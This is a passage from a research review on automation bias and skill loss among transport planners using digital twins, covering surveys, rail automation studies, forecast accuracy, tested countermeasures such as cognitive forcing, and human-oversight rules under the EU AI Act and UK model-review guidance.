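To catch a digital twin's mistakes, planners need at least four skills: making a rough estimate of traffic flow, judging whether a forecast is plausible, tracing a result to its assumptions, and knowing the site. None of these studies measures those skills in planners, and only some measure anything similar.

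A planner can make a sketch estimate in a few minutes. Suppose a closure sends 600 vehicles an hour down a single-lane street that already carries 400, and the traffic light there is green 40% of the time. If 1,800 vehicles an hour could pass under a constant green light, 720 can pass here. The other 280 join a queue, which at seven metres per vehicle would be almost two kilometres long after an hour. If the twin forecasts a delay of only a few seconds, the planner knows to check where those vehicles went. They may have taken another route, or the simulator may have deleted them after they waited too long. Volz's experiment comes closest to measuring this skill, because the students did similar arithmetic, although they worked out exact answers rather than estimates.

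The false instrument readings come closest to testing whether someone can judge plausibility. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, so they were weaker at following up the suspicion. But the pilots with a faulty altimeter had a second one in the cockpit that showed the true altitude. A planner has no second instrument for next year's traffic and has to compare the forecast with earlier closures and what she knows about how people travel.

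For a planner, tracing a result to its assumptions is the equivalent of the accountant's "deep origin of things". If a twin predicts that a closure will barely slow traffic, a planner should be able to find out how many drivers it allows to change route mid-journey, and ask what would happen if only half as many did. The accounting firm's case shows that an office can lose its understanding of a process while the software still produces acceptable results, but it does not measure how quickly that happens or how many errors the staff would have missed in the meantime.

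None of these studies measures site knowledge or anything like it, though that is the skill that would have kept the planner from sending traffic past the school. The pilots in the simulator had to keep track of their position, but Casner and colleagues deliberately chose an airport that most of them had never flown to. Site knowledge may not fade the way calculation does. A planner who lives in the city still walks its streets, and she might even notice areas on the twin's map that she has never visited. But her knowledge can also go out of date when a school opens a new gate or a clinic moves. A useful test would therefore include questions about things the twin leaves out, such as where children cross, and researchers would check the answers on the street.

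## Surveys, interviews and studies of how planners use models

Most of the recent evidence about planners themselves comes from surveys and interviews, because these are easier to run than a test of whether planners have lost a skill, which takes months and needs a comparison group. Older evidence comes from the record of transport forecasts, since planners relied on computer models for decades before anyone called them digital twins.

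### What surveys have asked

*Uses, opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in participatory urban planning*, a study by Finnish researchers, surveyed 34 town planners in municipalities with more than 20,000 inhabitants and followed up with 13 participants. The planners commonly used AI to summarise plans and report on environmental conditions, and thought it could help them analyse comments from the public. In these uses, AI provides analysis rather than making decisions. The study used the Delphi method, which brings participants' views closer together over several rounds, so agreement at the end is partly a product of the method.

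A study for WisDOT, Wisconsin's transport department, combined a nationwide US survey with expert interviews. Public agencies and other respondents saw AI quite differently. The study identifies asset management and operations as the near-term priorities for AI. The barriers include fragmented data and workforce readiness. The findings can help an agency decide where to use AI first, but they don't show whether its staff would check the AI's output.

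British research has concentrated on the barriers to adopting AI in transport. ITS UK's *New TRL Report Reveals What’s Holding Back AI in the Transport Sector* describes workshops that the research company TRL held with more than 60 people from the public, private and academic sectors. TRL's *Overcoming the Barriers to Adoption of AI in Transport* lists eight barriers, including workforce skills and accountability for decisions. Over-reliance isn't on the list, which is unsurprising in research on why people use AI too little.

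Two more surveys focus on adoption. According to RTIG's *Transport AI 2026* (2026), the first State of AI in UK Transport survey asked councils, consultants, engineers and suppliers about current and planned uses, skills, training and funding. TUMI (2026), an international initiative on urban mobility, launched a global survey in July to find out which data and digital tools transport planners use and what obstacles they face.

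*Human-AI Collaboration in TMC Operations* (Katsafanas, 2025) proposed a two- to three-year study of control room staff because the best way to combine operators and AI in traffic centres "remains undefined". One of its four questions was how to foster trust among operators, but none was about operators trusting the system too much. The project did not receive funding.

The American Planning Association's *AI and Knowledge Work* warns planners that frequent AI use may make them less likely to verify results. But the warning draws on research into office work in general, so it doesn't show how often this happens in planning offices.

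### Answers from neighbouring professions

CIC's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026) reports a survey by the Royal Institute of British Architects in which 61% of the architects surveyed agreed that AI would make it harder for people early in their careers to acquire essential skills and experience. They were making a prediction about junior colleagues, whom nobody tested. The share of practices using AI for most projects rose from 59% to 74% in a year.

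*De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025) is an analysis of more than 120 articles by designers of websites and apps, and of 62 Reddit posts with 1,575 comments. Most designers welcomed AI for repetitive work, but some worried about over-reliance and the loss of design skills. One complained that checking the output cancelled out the time saved. People who post about AI may have stronger opinions than their colleagues, so the study doesn't show how common these worries are.

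### Expert judgement and simulation in European rail

Europe's Rail, an EU research partnership, has studied how railway staff would work with automatic train operation, in which the train accelerates, brakes and stops by itself while a driver supervises. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) lists de-skilling and over-reliance among the risks. The list comes from published research and expert judgement, and the report's simulation did not test either risk.

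Five experts on human factors drew up the list, and specialists in rail operations reviewed it. The experts reason that drivers who no longer control the speed may lose that skill and their knowledge of the route, although they would need both if the automation failed. Conversely, drivers trained mainly for automatic trains could forget how to use the system if few such trains were running. The report cites a 2019 derailment on the Bucharest metro as an example of over-reliance. The experts' reasoning is plausible, but they do not estimate how often either problem occurs.

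The simulation took place in Utrecht with 26 Dutch staff: seven train drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers. Network controllers reroute, reschedule and cancel trains, so their work is the closest to planning. Each team dealt with a delay and a disruption, first with ordinary trains and then with automatic ones.

In the delay scenario, the traffic controllers' average workload rating rose from 2.8 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale, and the network controllers' rose from 2.2 to 3.3. Participants said the scenarios felt easier the second time because they already knew them, so the true increase may have been larger. But software faults and an unfamiliar stretch of railway may have added to the workload. Average trust in automation among all participants fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5 (p = 0.045).

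None of this shows over-reliance or lost skill. Because of technical faults, Dressler and colleagues did not analyse how well anyone performed. The traffic management software also gave no advice on resolving conflicts between trains, so the controllers had no bad advice to accept. The drivers spent only about an hour with the automatic train, far too little time to lose their driving skills.

The staff also ranked 15 factors that might matter in a move to automatic trains. In the 22 usable answers, the risk from changing roles, including de-skilling, came fifth overall. It came fourth among drivers and outside the top five among traffic and network controllers. But the order is uncertain. The report scores each factor as

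share of participants who selected it × (16 − average rank)

By this formula, involving users in development scores 12.9 and a well-functioning system scores 11.9, yet the report ranks the well-functioning system first. In any case, a low rank would mean only that staff considered other things, such as sufficient training, more important, not that they thought de-skilling was unlikely.

In the discussions, traffic controllers said they sometimes find errors in the timetable, such as a train planned to run at 100 km/h when its rolling stock can reach only 80. They can catch such errors because they know the trains, much as a planner who knows the streets can catch a diversion that sends traffic past a school.

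Kolkman, Kusumastuti and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Transitions to Automation*, reviewed 14 studies of how transport organisations introduced automation and digital systems. Only one, on shipping, listed skill degradation as a barrier, while four listed poor adoption of the system. This is weak evidence that de-skilling is rare. The researchers searched for studies of change management, and workers can lose skills without slowing a system's introduction. The rail report includes the same review, so the two documents don't count as separate evidence.

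### An index of readiness for digital twins

In TransiT's interview *Helping humans get ready for digital twins*, the researcher Muhammad Shujaat Mubarik describes his team's search for ways to measure whether staff are ready to use a digital twin. They found frameworks for digital skills and for technology readiness in general, but very little on digital twins in complex systems such as transport. The team is now developing a Human Capital Readiness Index, which organisations could use to find gaps in their staff's skills.

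The planned index covers technical skills in data analysis, AI, cybersecurity, modelling and decision support. It also covers behavioural strengths, including problem-solving, collaboration, coping with too much information and openness to data-driven decisions. It does not list knowledge of the site or checking results against outside evidence, although a test of modelling or problem-solving could include such checks.

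Openness to data-driven decisions would need careful scoring, because a planner who approved every recommendation might look very open, while one who delayed a diversion to call a school might look resistant. A readiness index also describes staff at only one point in time. To detect de-skilling, an agency would have to repeat the test over several years and include tasks done without the twin.

### How far forecasts miss

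Once a project is finished, researchers can compare its forecast with the actual traffic, a check that surveys cannot provide. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl did this for 210 road and rail projects in 14 countries in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005). On average, rail projects carried about 51% fewer passengers than forecast. Road traffic was 9.5% higher than forecast on average, but half of the road forecasts were too high or too low by more than 20%. Accuracy did not improve over the 30 years of data.

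Later results for roads look better. *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020), a study led by Greg Erhardt for the US National Academies, compared forecasts with traffic counts for almost 1,300 road projects. Traffic was 6% below the forecast on average, and the average error, ignoring direction, was 17%.

Errors of this size don't show why anyone accepted the forecasts. A forecaster in 1990 could not have known the price of fuel in 2005, and a planner who used the best forecast available was not over-relying on it. An error that persists in one direction, as it did for rail, needs an explanation other than bad luck, which should have made forecasts too low about as often as too high.

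### Four explanations for the same shortfall

One explanation is that planners trusted the model. If it overestimates how many drivers will switch to a new tram, and nobody compares its forecast with actual figures from earlier trams, the same error will recur in city after city.

A second explanation is optimism. Forecasters may sincerely believe that the housing along the tram line will be finished on time and that the trams will run reliably.

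Flyvbjerg emphasises a third, strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters bend forecasts to win approval or money. In the 2005 study, deliberately slanted forecasts were among the main causes given for errors in rail forecasts. For roads, the main causes given were uncertainty about how many trips people would make and how land would develop. Rail promoters often have to compete for government grants, which would give them a stronger motive to slant their forecasts.

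Eliasson and Fosgerau proposed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013) that shortfalls may result from how projects are selected, even if nobody lied or trusted a model too much. Suppose every proposed tram line would carry 10,000 passengers a day, and forecasts are equally likely to be 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000. The forecasts are right on average, but if the government funds only lines with a forecast above 11,000, every line it builds will carry 17% fewer passengers than forecast. The random errors would have to be much larger than in this example to produce a shortfall as large as the one for rail.

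In strategic misrepresentation, a planner starts with the forecast she wants and changes the model until it produces that forecast. She may understand the model's weaknesses very well, because she has to know which assumption to change. This differs from automation bias, in which a planner defers to the model.

| Explanation | Does the forecaster believe the figure? | Evidence that would support it |
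|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model | Yes | She had contrary evidence and did not examine it, and the errors follow the model's faults even when they hurt a favoured scheme |
| Optimism | Yes | Her private estimates are as high as the published ones |
| Strategic misrepresentation | No | She discarded lower forecasts, and errors grow when more money depends on approval |
| Selection | Yes | Forecasts are right on average for schemes that a government built regardless of the forecast |

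An agency could separate some of these explanations by giving two teams the same model and data but telling only one which scheme the mayor prefers. If the informed team produced higher forecasts for that scheme, the difference would have to come from optimism or misrepresentation, because both teams would be relying on the same model. To distinguish optimism from misrepresentation, the agency would need the informed team's discarded runs and private estimates.

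Two of the explanations can also apply to one decision. A consultant might knowingly misrepresent a forecast, and a council official might then approve it without checking because it came from a model. The official may have shown automation bias. As with the InterCity West Coast franchise, it is impossible to tell from a wrong figure alone who made which mistake.

### How planning offices use results

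The American planning scholar Martin Wachs wrote in *Ethics and Advocacy in Forecasting for Public Policy* (1990) that planners, engineers and economists had told him they had to revise forecasts repeatedly until their superiors were satisfied. Flyvbjerg's *Rationality and Power* (1998), a study of a traffic plan in the Danish city of Aalborg, describes officials who chose the site of a bus terminal first and then used the technical assessment to justify it. Both works describe particular cases and don't show how common such practices are.

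Other offices may be unable to question a model because they never see it. For *The Urban Model Platform* (2025), researchers interviewed city officials about simulation in an urban digital twin. The officials described a fragmented and understaffed planning system. One said of the people who supply results, "They return a pdf." A planner with only a PDF can't change an assumption to see whether the conclusion still holds. One official wanted the city to own its noise model after paying for it, so that staff could keep using it. Another said residents sometimes want to know which variants the city considered and which parameters led to the result.

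A shared twin would give planners that access, but it would also make it easier to run the model many times and pick a convenient result. When each run took a consultant a month, 20 runs were too expensive. Suppose that different plausible assumptions give passenger forecasts that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean. The highest of 20 runs will then be, on average, about 19% above the mean, and a promoter could publish it and still defend every assumption behind it.

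A record of every run would show whether this had happened. It would also help to identify automation bias, because it would distinguish a planner who ran the model once and accepted the result from one who ran it 20 times and kept the highest result.

### What planners can and cannot report about themselves

Planners can reliably report which tools they use, whether their workload has grown and what worries them. If the European rail staff say that automatic trains gave them more to do, that is direct evidence of how the work felt. Workload also matters for reliance, because poor advice did more harm to busy participants in the FAA's first rerouting experiment.

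Planners have difficulty reporting their own automation bias, because a planner who overlooks something, such as a school, doesn't know there was anything to report. Skill loss is also hard to report, since people may not notice their own decline.

Low trust ratings are also easy to misread as a sign of healthy caution. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a survey of 130 public sector staff in Scotland who use AI every day but rate their trust in it at 4.5 out of 10 on average. This low trust may not protect them from bad advice, because people in the truck-planning experiment trusted the worse systems less and still produced worse plans with them.

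*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 63 people how far they trusted AI-written summaries of research without further human checking. The average rating was 3.02 out of 5, and those who expected the system to save more time tended to trust it more (correlation 0.30). The study does not treat a high rating as evidence that someone would skip the check, because the rating measures an attitude and not what the person did.

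The surveys and experiments also seem to point to different main problems. Transport organisations worry that staff will not adopt AI, while many experiments found that people accept too much of its advice. Both problems could be real, because an office may take years to buy a digital twin and its planners may then stop questioning it within months.

More specific questions would make surveys more useful. Interviewers for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) asked hospital staff who plan radiotherapy with an AI tool how many alternative plans they prepared and how often they double-checked the tool's suggestions. A transport agency could ask its planners the same questions and compare the answers with its files. Unlike a trust score, this comparison could show, for example, that a planner recalls drawing two alternatives for every closure when the files contain none.

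## Tests of countermeasures and what the law requires

An agency whose planners seldom draw alternatives or check the digital twin's output can train them differently, change the order of their tasks, or change what the twin displays. Researchers have tested such remedies on students, pilots, trainee teachers and people recruited online, though none of the tests involved transport planners. Several remedies reduced the number of bad recommendations that people accepted, but none reduced it to zero.

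### Letting trainees see the system fail

Warning people that an aid can fail has less effect than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students to run the same simulated life-support plant that Manzey and colleagues used later. All the students learned to find faults by hand and were told that the aid could fail. The aid worked perfectly throughout training for half of them, but for the rest it did not report two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards what they had missed.

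In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. After experiencing that one failure, the first group did almost as well as the second. When the aid missed another fault, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it too.

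Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. The two groups did about equally badly. Students who had seen the aid miss a fault still believed its diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which trainees saw wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful when the aid raised no alarm.

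People therefore seem to learn to distrust one function at a time. A training day for planners would need a recommended diversion that runs past a school, to guard against commission errors, and a list of problems that omits the school, to guard against omission errors. The agency could build both from old plans, which would avoid the loss of trust that Bainbridge feared from planting faults in live work. The training would mainly require a day of staff time and the effort of inventing plausible faults.

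The students took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment can't show whether the lesson would last until a planner meets a serious error a year later. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Prevention is a strict standard, and a fall in missed faults from 80% to 18% would be worth having even if it fades. They also found that the bias affects both teams and individuals, which is a reason not to rely on a second signature.

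### Making people answer for their decisions

People who expect to have to justify a decision might check the evidence more carefully before making it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that participants made fewer errors with an automated aid when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But Mosier and colleagues had found that the same kind of pressure made no significant difference to professional pilots.

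Pilots are already accountable for their flying, so an experimenter's request may have added little. Planners who sign their plans are in much the same position, and may already know that they are "responsible for the final decision" when an agency announces it.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to withhold judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid participants for accuracy, they asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, but they still rarely withheld judgement. An approval form that offers only "approve" and "reject" gives a planner no way to withhold judgement. A third box for "site visit needed" would be easy to add, but nobody seems to have tested one.

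If a manager asks planners for reasons only when they reject the digital twin's recommendation, approving it becomes the easier choice, whatever the evidence.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy, called cognitive forcing, requires people to think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a pictured meal. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one version, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In another, they had to click to see the AI's answer, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some worked without AI.

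| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. Across all the questions, AI users' accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without it, compared with 42% for people without AI.

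The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that writing down an answer works better than a short wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An agency that chose between two versions of a digital twin based on which one planners preferred could end up with the less safe one.

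*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) used a task closer to planning. Trainee teachers read about a classroom problem, then chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. One group recorded a choice before seeing the AI's recommendation, while another saw the recommendation first. Half the recommendations contained a deliberate error written in confident professional language.

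When the advice was misleading, the group that judged first gave the right final answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the other group. The group that judged first copied the whole misleading recommendation 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the other group. When the advice was good, the groups were right 65.2% and 66.2% of the time, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

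A loss of one percentage point would still matter if good advice were far more common than bad. If planners responded exactly as these trainees did to a digital twin that was wrong 2% of the time, then in every 1,000 recommendations, judging first would prevent about three mistakes on the 20 bad ones and cause about ten on the 980 good ones. Judging first would be worthwhile only if each prevented mistake did more than three times as much harm as each new one. That could easily be true if the prevented mistakes were diversions past a school, but not if they were slightly slower routes through an industrial estate. The experiment was too small to measure the loss with good advice precisely, so the true loss could be zero or several times larger.

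*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) provides further evidence of this loss. It found that people reading clinical images relied less on the AI if they recorded a diagnosis first, but also did slightly worse when the AI was right. The AI outperformed both groups, so people who kept their first diagnosis often kept one that was worse than the AI's.

People who write down their own judgement first can still change it after seeing wrong advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of three defendants from witness statements. The AI was right about the first two and wrong about the third. Among participants who judged the third case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right at first, but only 43% were right after seeing it. In the group that saw the assessment before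 making any judgement, 34% were right, which was not a statistically significant difference from 43%.

Only 25 of these 150 people adopted the AI's verdict, and most of the others who made errors changed their answer to a "medium" probability of guilt. A planner might compromise in a similar way by approving the twin's diversion with an extra warning sign. Her first judgement would at least remain on file, so a colleague could see that she had originally chosen a safer route.

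### When explanations help

Developers often propose that systems explain their recommendations so that users can spot bad reasoning. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants and conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI. Effort spent on checking reduced complacency more than explanations did.

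The review leaves out conference papers, where human-computer interaction researchers publish much of their work. Its conclusion is also only a general one, covering very different kinds of explanations.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) is more hopeful. As *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises it, the paper argues that explanations help only if they make checking the advice easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it. In the formula for when a check is worthwhile, such an explanation lowers c, the effort of checking. For example, a map that marks every street without a traffic counter lowers c because the planner can see at once where to look, whereas a statement that the twin chose a route "because it minimises delay" does not.

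Showing users the source of a claim may help them more than explaining it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes an experiment in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. A digital twin could similarly link each forecast to the counts behind it, with their dates and locations.

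### Showing how reliable the advice is

The FAA's Human Factors Design Standard advises that a decision aid should indicate how certain its analysis is and give the basis for that estimate. This is meant to make people check more when certainty is low. In the agency's rerouting experiment, participants who knew when the tool was reliable chose better routes under a heavy workload, though chance may have contributed to the result.

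One group in the meal experiment saw a message giving the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. Buçinca and colleagues report that this group did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes another study, in which users were less likely to accept wrong answers that began with words like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrasing.

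A digital twin's uncertainty range can also mislead planners, because it covers only the quantities that the twin models. The twin might correctly forecast a delay of between 30 and 50 seconds on a diversion but leave out the children crossing the road between the cars. The planner would learn more about this route from a fixed notice that the twin contains no pedestrians than from a precise percentage, although people stop reading fixed notices.

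### Keeping skills in practice

The remedies so far depend on planners being able to recognise a bad recommendation when they look properly, and they need practice to keep that ability. Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting Skill Decay*, compared kinds of refresher for people who had learned to operate a simulated process plant, and found that refreshers generally helped them retain what they had learned. But starting up a plant follows a fixed sequence of steps, and planners have no such sequence to rehearse for judging a diversion.

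Aviation relies on regular practice at work. In 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Measurements by Casner and colleagues suggest that this may protect the skill that fades less, because the pilots they tested could still steer well but lost track of where they were. A transport agency could make the same mistake if its planners calculated traffic flows by hand once a year but nobody practised asking who uses a street.

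How often planners need to practise is unknown, and the group in Volz's study that alternated between the app and the slide rule was too small to determine this. Experienced planners may need far less practice than students, but they would probably benefit from feedback on their mistakes.

### A procedure for a planning office

These findings suggest a procedure that a planning office could try. In an invented example, a city must close a bridge for six weeks, and 500 vehicles an hour will need another route.

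Before opening the digital twin, the planner writes half a page. She expects 350 vehicles to use the ring road and 150 to cut through Mill Lane. The busiest junction on the ring road can handle 1,200 vehicles an hour and already carries 900, so she expects it to be 50 over capacity, with a growing queue. She prefers to sign the ring road as the diversion and lengthen the green light there. She also notes a clinic on Mill Lane from the ordinary city map.

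Then she looks at the twin's recommendation to sign Mill Lane. The twin forecasts 400 vehicles an hour there, 250 more than she did. She asks what the forecast assumes and finds that Mill Lane has no traffic counter and that the twin leaves out pedestrians. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) supports this step. In that trial of writing with AI, making people examine the AI's assumptions reduced over-reliance without adding to their mental load. Participants considered a design based on "what if" questions more helpful, but it worked less consistently.

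Next she has the twin simulate her own option to compare both on the same measures. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that cognitive forcing usually gives people information about the machine's choice but nothing useful about the alternatives. Here the comparison shows that her ring-road queue would block a bus lane, which she had overlooked. She keeps the ring road, changes the signal timing to protect the buses, and raises her estimate for Mill Lane from 150 to 200 vehicles an hour. Her weight of advice is (200 − 150) / (400 − 150) = 0.2, meaning she moved a fifth of the way towards the twin's forecast.

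Finally, she explains in two sentences what she changed and why, citing evidence from outside the twin where she has it. She should also explain a decision to change nothing. If planners had to give reasons only for changes, they would have an incentive to keep their first idea, and the office would go from relying on the twin too much to relying on it too little.

For perhaps one plan in ten, the planner completes the design before the twin runs. The office then simulates her plan before anyone puts out a sign, so she learns what she missed without the public bearing the risk of her practice. After the closure, somebody compares her estimate and the twin's forecast with what happened on the street.

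| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Train with both kinds of failure | Tested on students in a simulator, each kind separately, with no test of how long the effect lasts |
| Write an estimate and a preferred option first | Tested on online participants and trainee teachers, with mixed results for final decisions |
| Examine the twin's assumptions | Tested in AI-assisted writing |
| Simulate the planner's own option too | Inferred from the limits of cognitive forcing |
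| Explain any change, or the lack of one | Inferred from experiments on accountability |
| Plan one scheme in ten without the twin | Inferred from research on practice, with no evidence for the figure of one in ten |

Nobody has tested the steps together. They could reinforce each other, or planners could come to treat them as paperwork and look at the twin's recommendation before writing their independent estimates. The office could prevent that by having the software withhold the recommendation until the planner has saved her estimate.

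The estimated cost is modest. If the extra work takes 45 minutes per plan at €60 an hour, 50 plans cost €2,250 a year. If the twin makes one error a year that would cost €40,000, the procedure pays for itself once it raises the chance of catching that error by about six percentage points. The trainee teachers gained 16 points by judging first. However, the calculation leaves out good recommendations that planners wrongly reject, and an overstretched office may not have 45 minutes to spare for each plan.

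An office with little time could reserve the full procedure for streets with schools, clinics or no traffic counters. It would need an independent map to identify those streets, because the twin's own map may omit the features that make them risky.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the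 system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Researchers set a higher goal than awareness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Awareness alone did not protect the students in the life-support plant. Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who argue that the Act does not adequately deal with automation bias in decisions that people and AI share. A supplier that adds a warning to the manual may make planners more aware of the problem without helping them find the school.

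### Which transport systems count as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. As passed in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A European version of the speed-limit system on Interstate 24 would probably qualify, because it slows drivers before they reach a queue. A live twin that recommends diversions after a crash qualifies less clearly. Its supplier might argue that it only reduces delay, and a regulator might argue that a bad diversion endangers people.

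A tool that forecasts traffic in 2045 for a proposed junction may fall outside the Act's list, since it neither manages nor operates traffic. The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A traffic simulator that runs entirely on rules written by engineers may not count as AI. The law is therefore likely to be strictest about tools that manage live traffic, where mistakes come to light soonest. Planners get feedback more slowly, and a dangerous junction can injure people for decades.

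This division could be awkward for the Catalan government's planned twin, because planners and control room staff would use the same model. The Act classifies a system by the purpose its supplier intends. The oversight duties would apply if that purpose includes a safety function in live traffic, but might not if a supplier sold similar software only for long-range planning. The list includes road traffic but not railways, and rail equipment has its own EU safety legislation.

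None of these duties applies yet. For the systems on the list, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The Catalan twin may not be operational until 2029, so its developers still have time to plan for oversight before they settle the design.

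### Reviewing models in the UK

British government rules cover long-range forecasts more directly, because they apply to important models whether or not they use AI. The rules grew out of the failed West Coast rail competition. The Macpherson review of 2013 recommended that every model critical to a department's business have a named senior owner and be checked in proportion to the risk. The Treasury's *Aqua Book* (2015) turned this into guidance. It gives separate roles to the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst who produces it and the person who assures its quality by checking that the model is built correctly and suits the question.

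Under these rules, somebody other than the modeller should have asked why the West Coast bidders faced inconsistent capital requirements. The rules would also help a planning office where only one person understands the digital twin, if it can find a second person who knows enough to review the work.

The rules suit a model that an analyst finishes and hands over better than one that recalibrates itself every few minutes. A twin approved in January could have new counters, new software and a different forecast for the same closure by June. An office could repeat the review after every major change and run a fixed set of past closures through the twin each month. These checks would still examine only the model, and the office would have to test its planners to find out whether they notice the model's mistakes.

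### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight that the policies expect. Green argues that the policies can also do harm by lending legitimacy to flawed systems, since an agency can defend almost any algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person instead of on the agency that bought the system.

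Agudo and colleagues report that prison officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, an algorithm that estimates the risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Fewer than two in ten of the inmates it classes as high risk go on to reoffend, and the software does not display this figure. The low rate of disagreement suggests that officials change few of the results, but it doesn't prove over-reliance, because the algorithm may be right about the many inmates it classes as low risk.

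In a planning office, the objection would apply to a planner who has ten minutes to approve a diversion and no access to the assumptions behind it. If a child is hurt on the route, the city can use her signature to show that she was responsible, even though she had no realistic chance of finding the fault. The signallers on the Cambrian lines were in a similar position, since their screen showed speed limits as confirmed when the trains had never received them.

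Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would be able to review the agency's case.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They write that oversight can fail easily, and that a bad design creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. But they argue that agencies can design oversight properly and measure it. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a signature that doesn't change results has no value.

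They also argue that one person checking each output is not enough. In a transport agency, the planner would check individual diversions, while an analyst would look for patterns across hundreds of them, such as complaints that cluster around schools. A compliance officer could order changes to the twin or suspend its use. This arrangement could help catch rare errors, because an analyst with the records of twenty planners might see a pattern that no single planner could.

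The reply works only if agencies run the tests and act on the results. Suppose an agency plants 40 faulty diversions in a training exercise and its planners catch 12. Better training and more time might raise that number. If they don't, requiring those planners to approve every route would falsely reassure residents. The agency would do better to stop the twin from recommending diversions on the kinds of street where its planners miss the faults.
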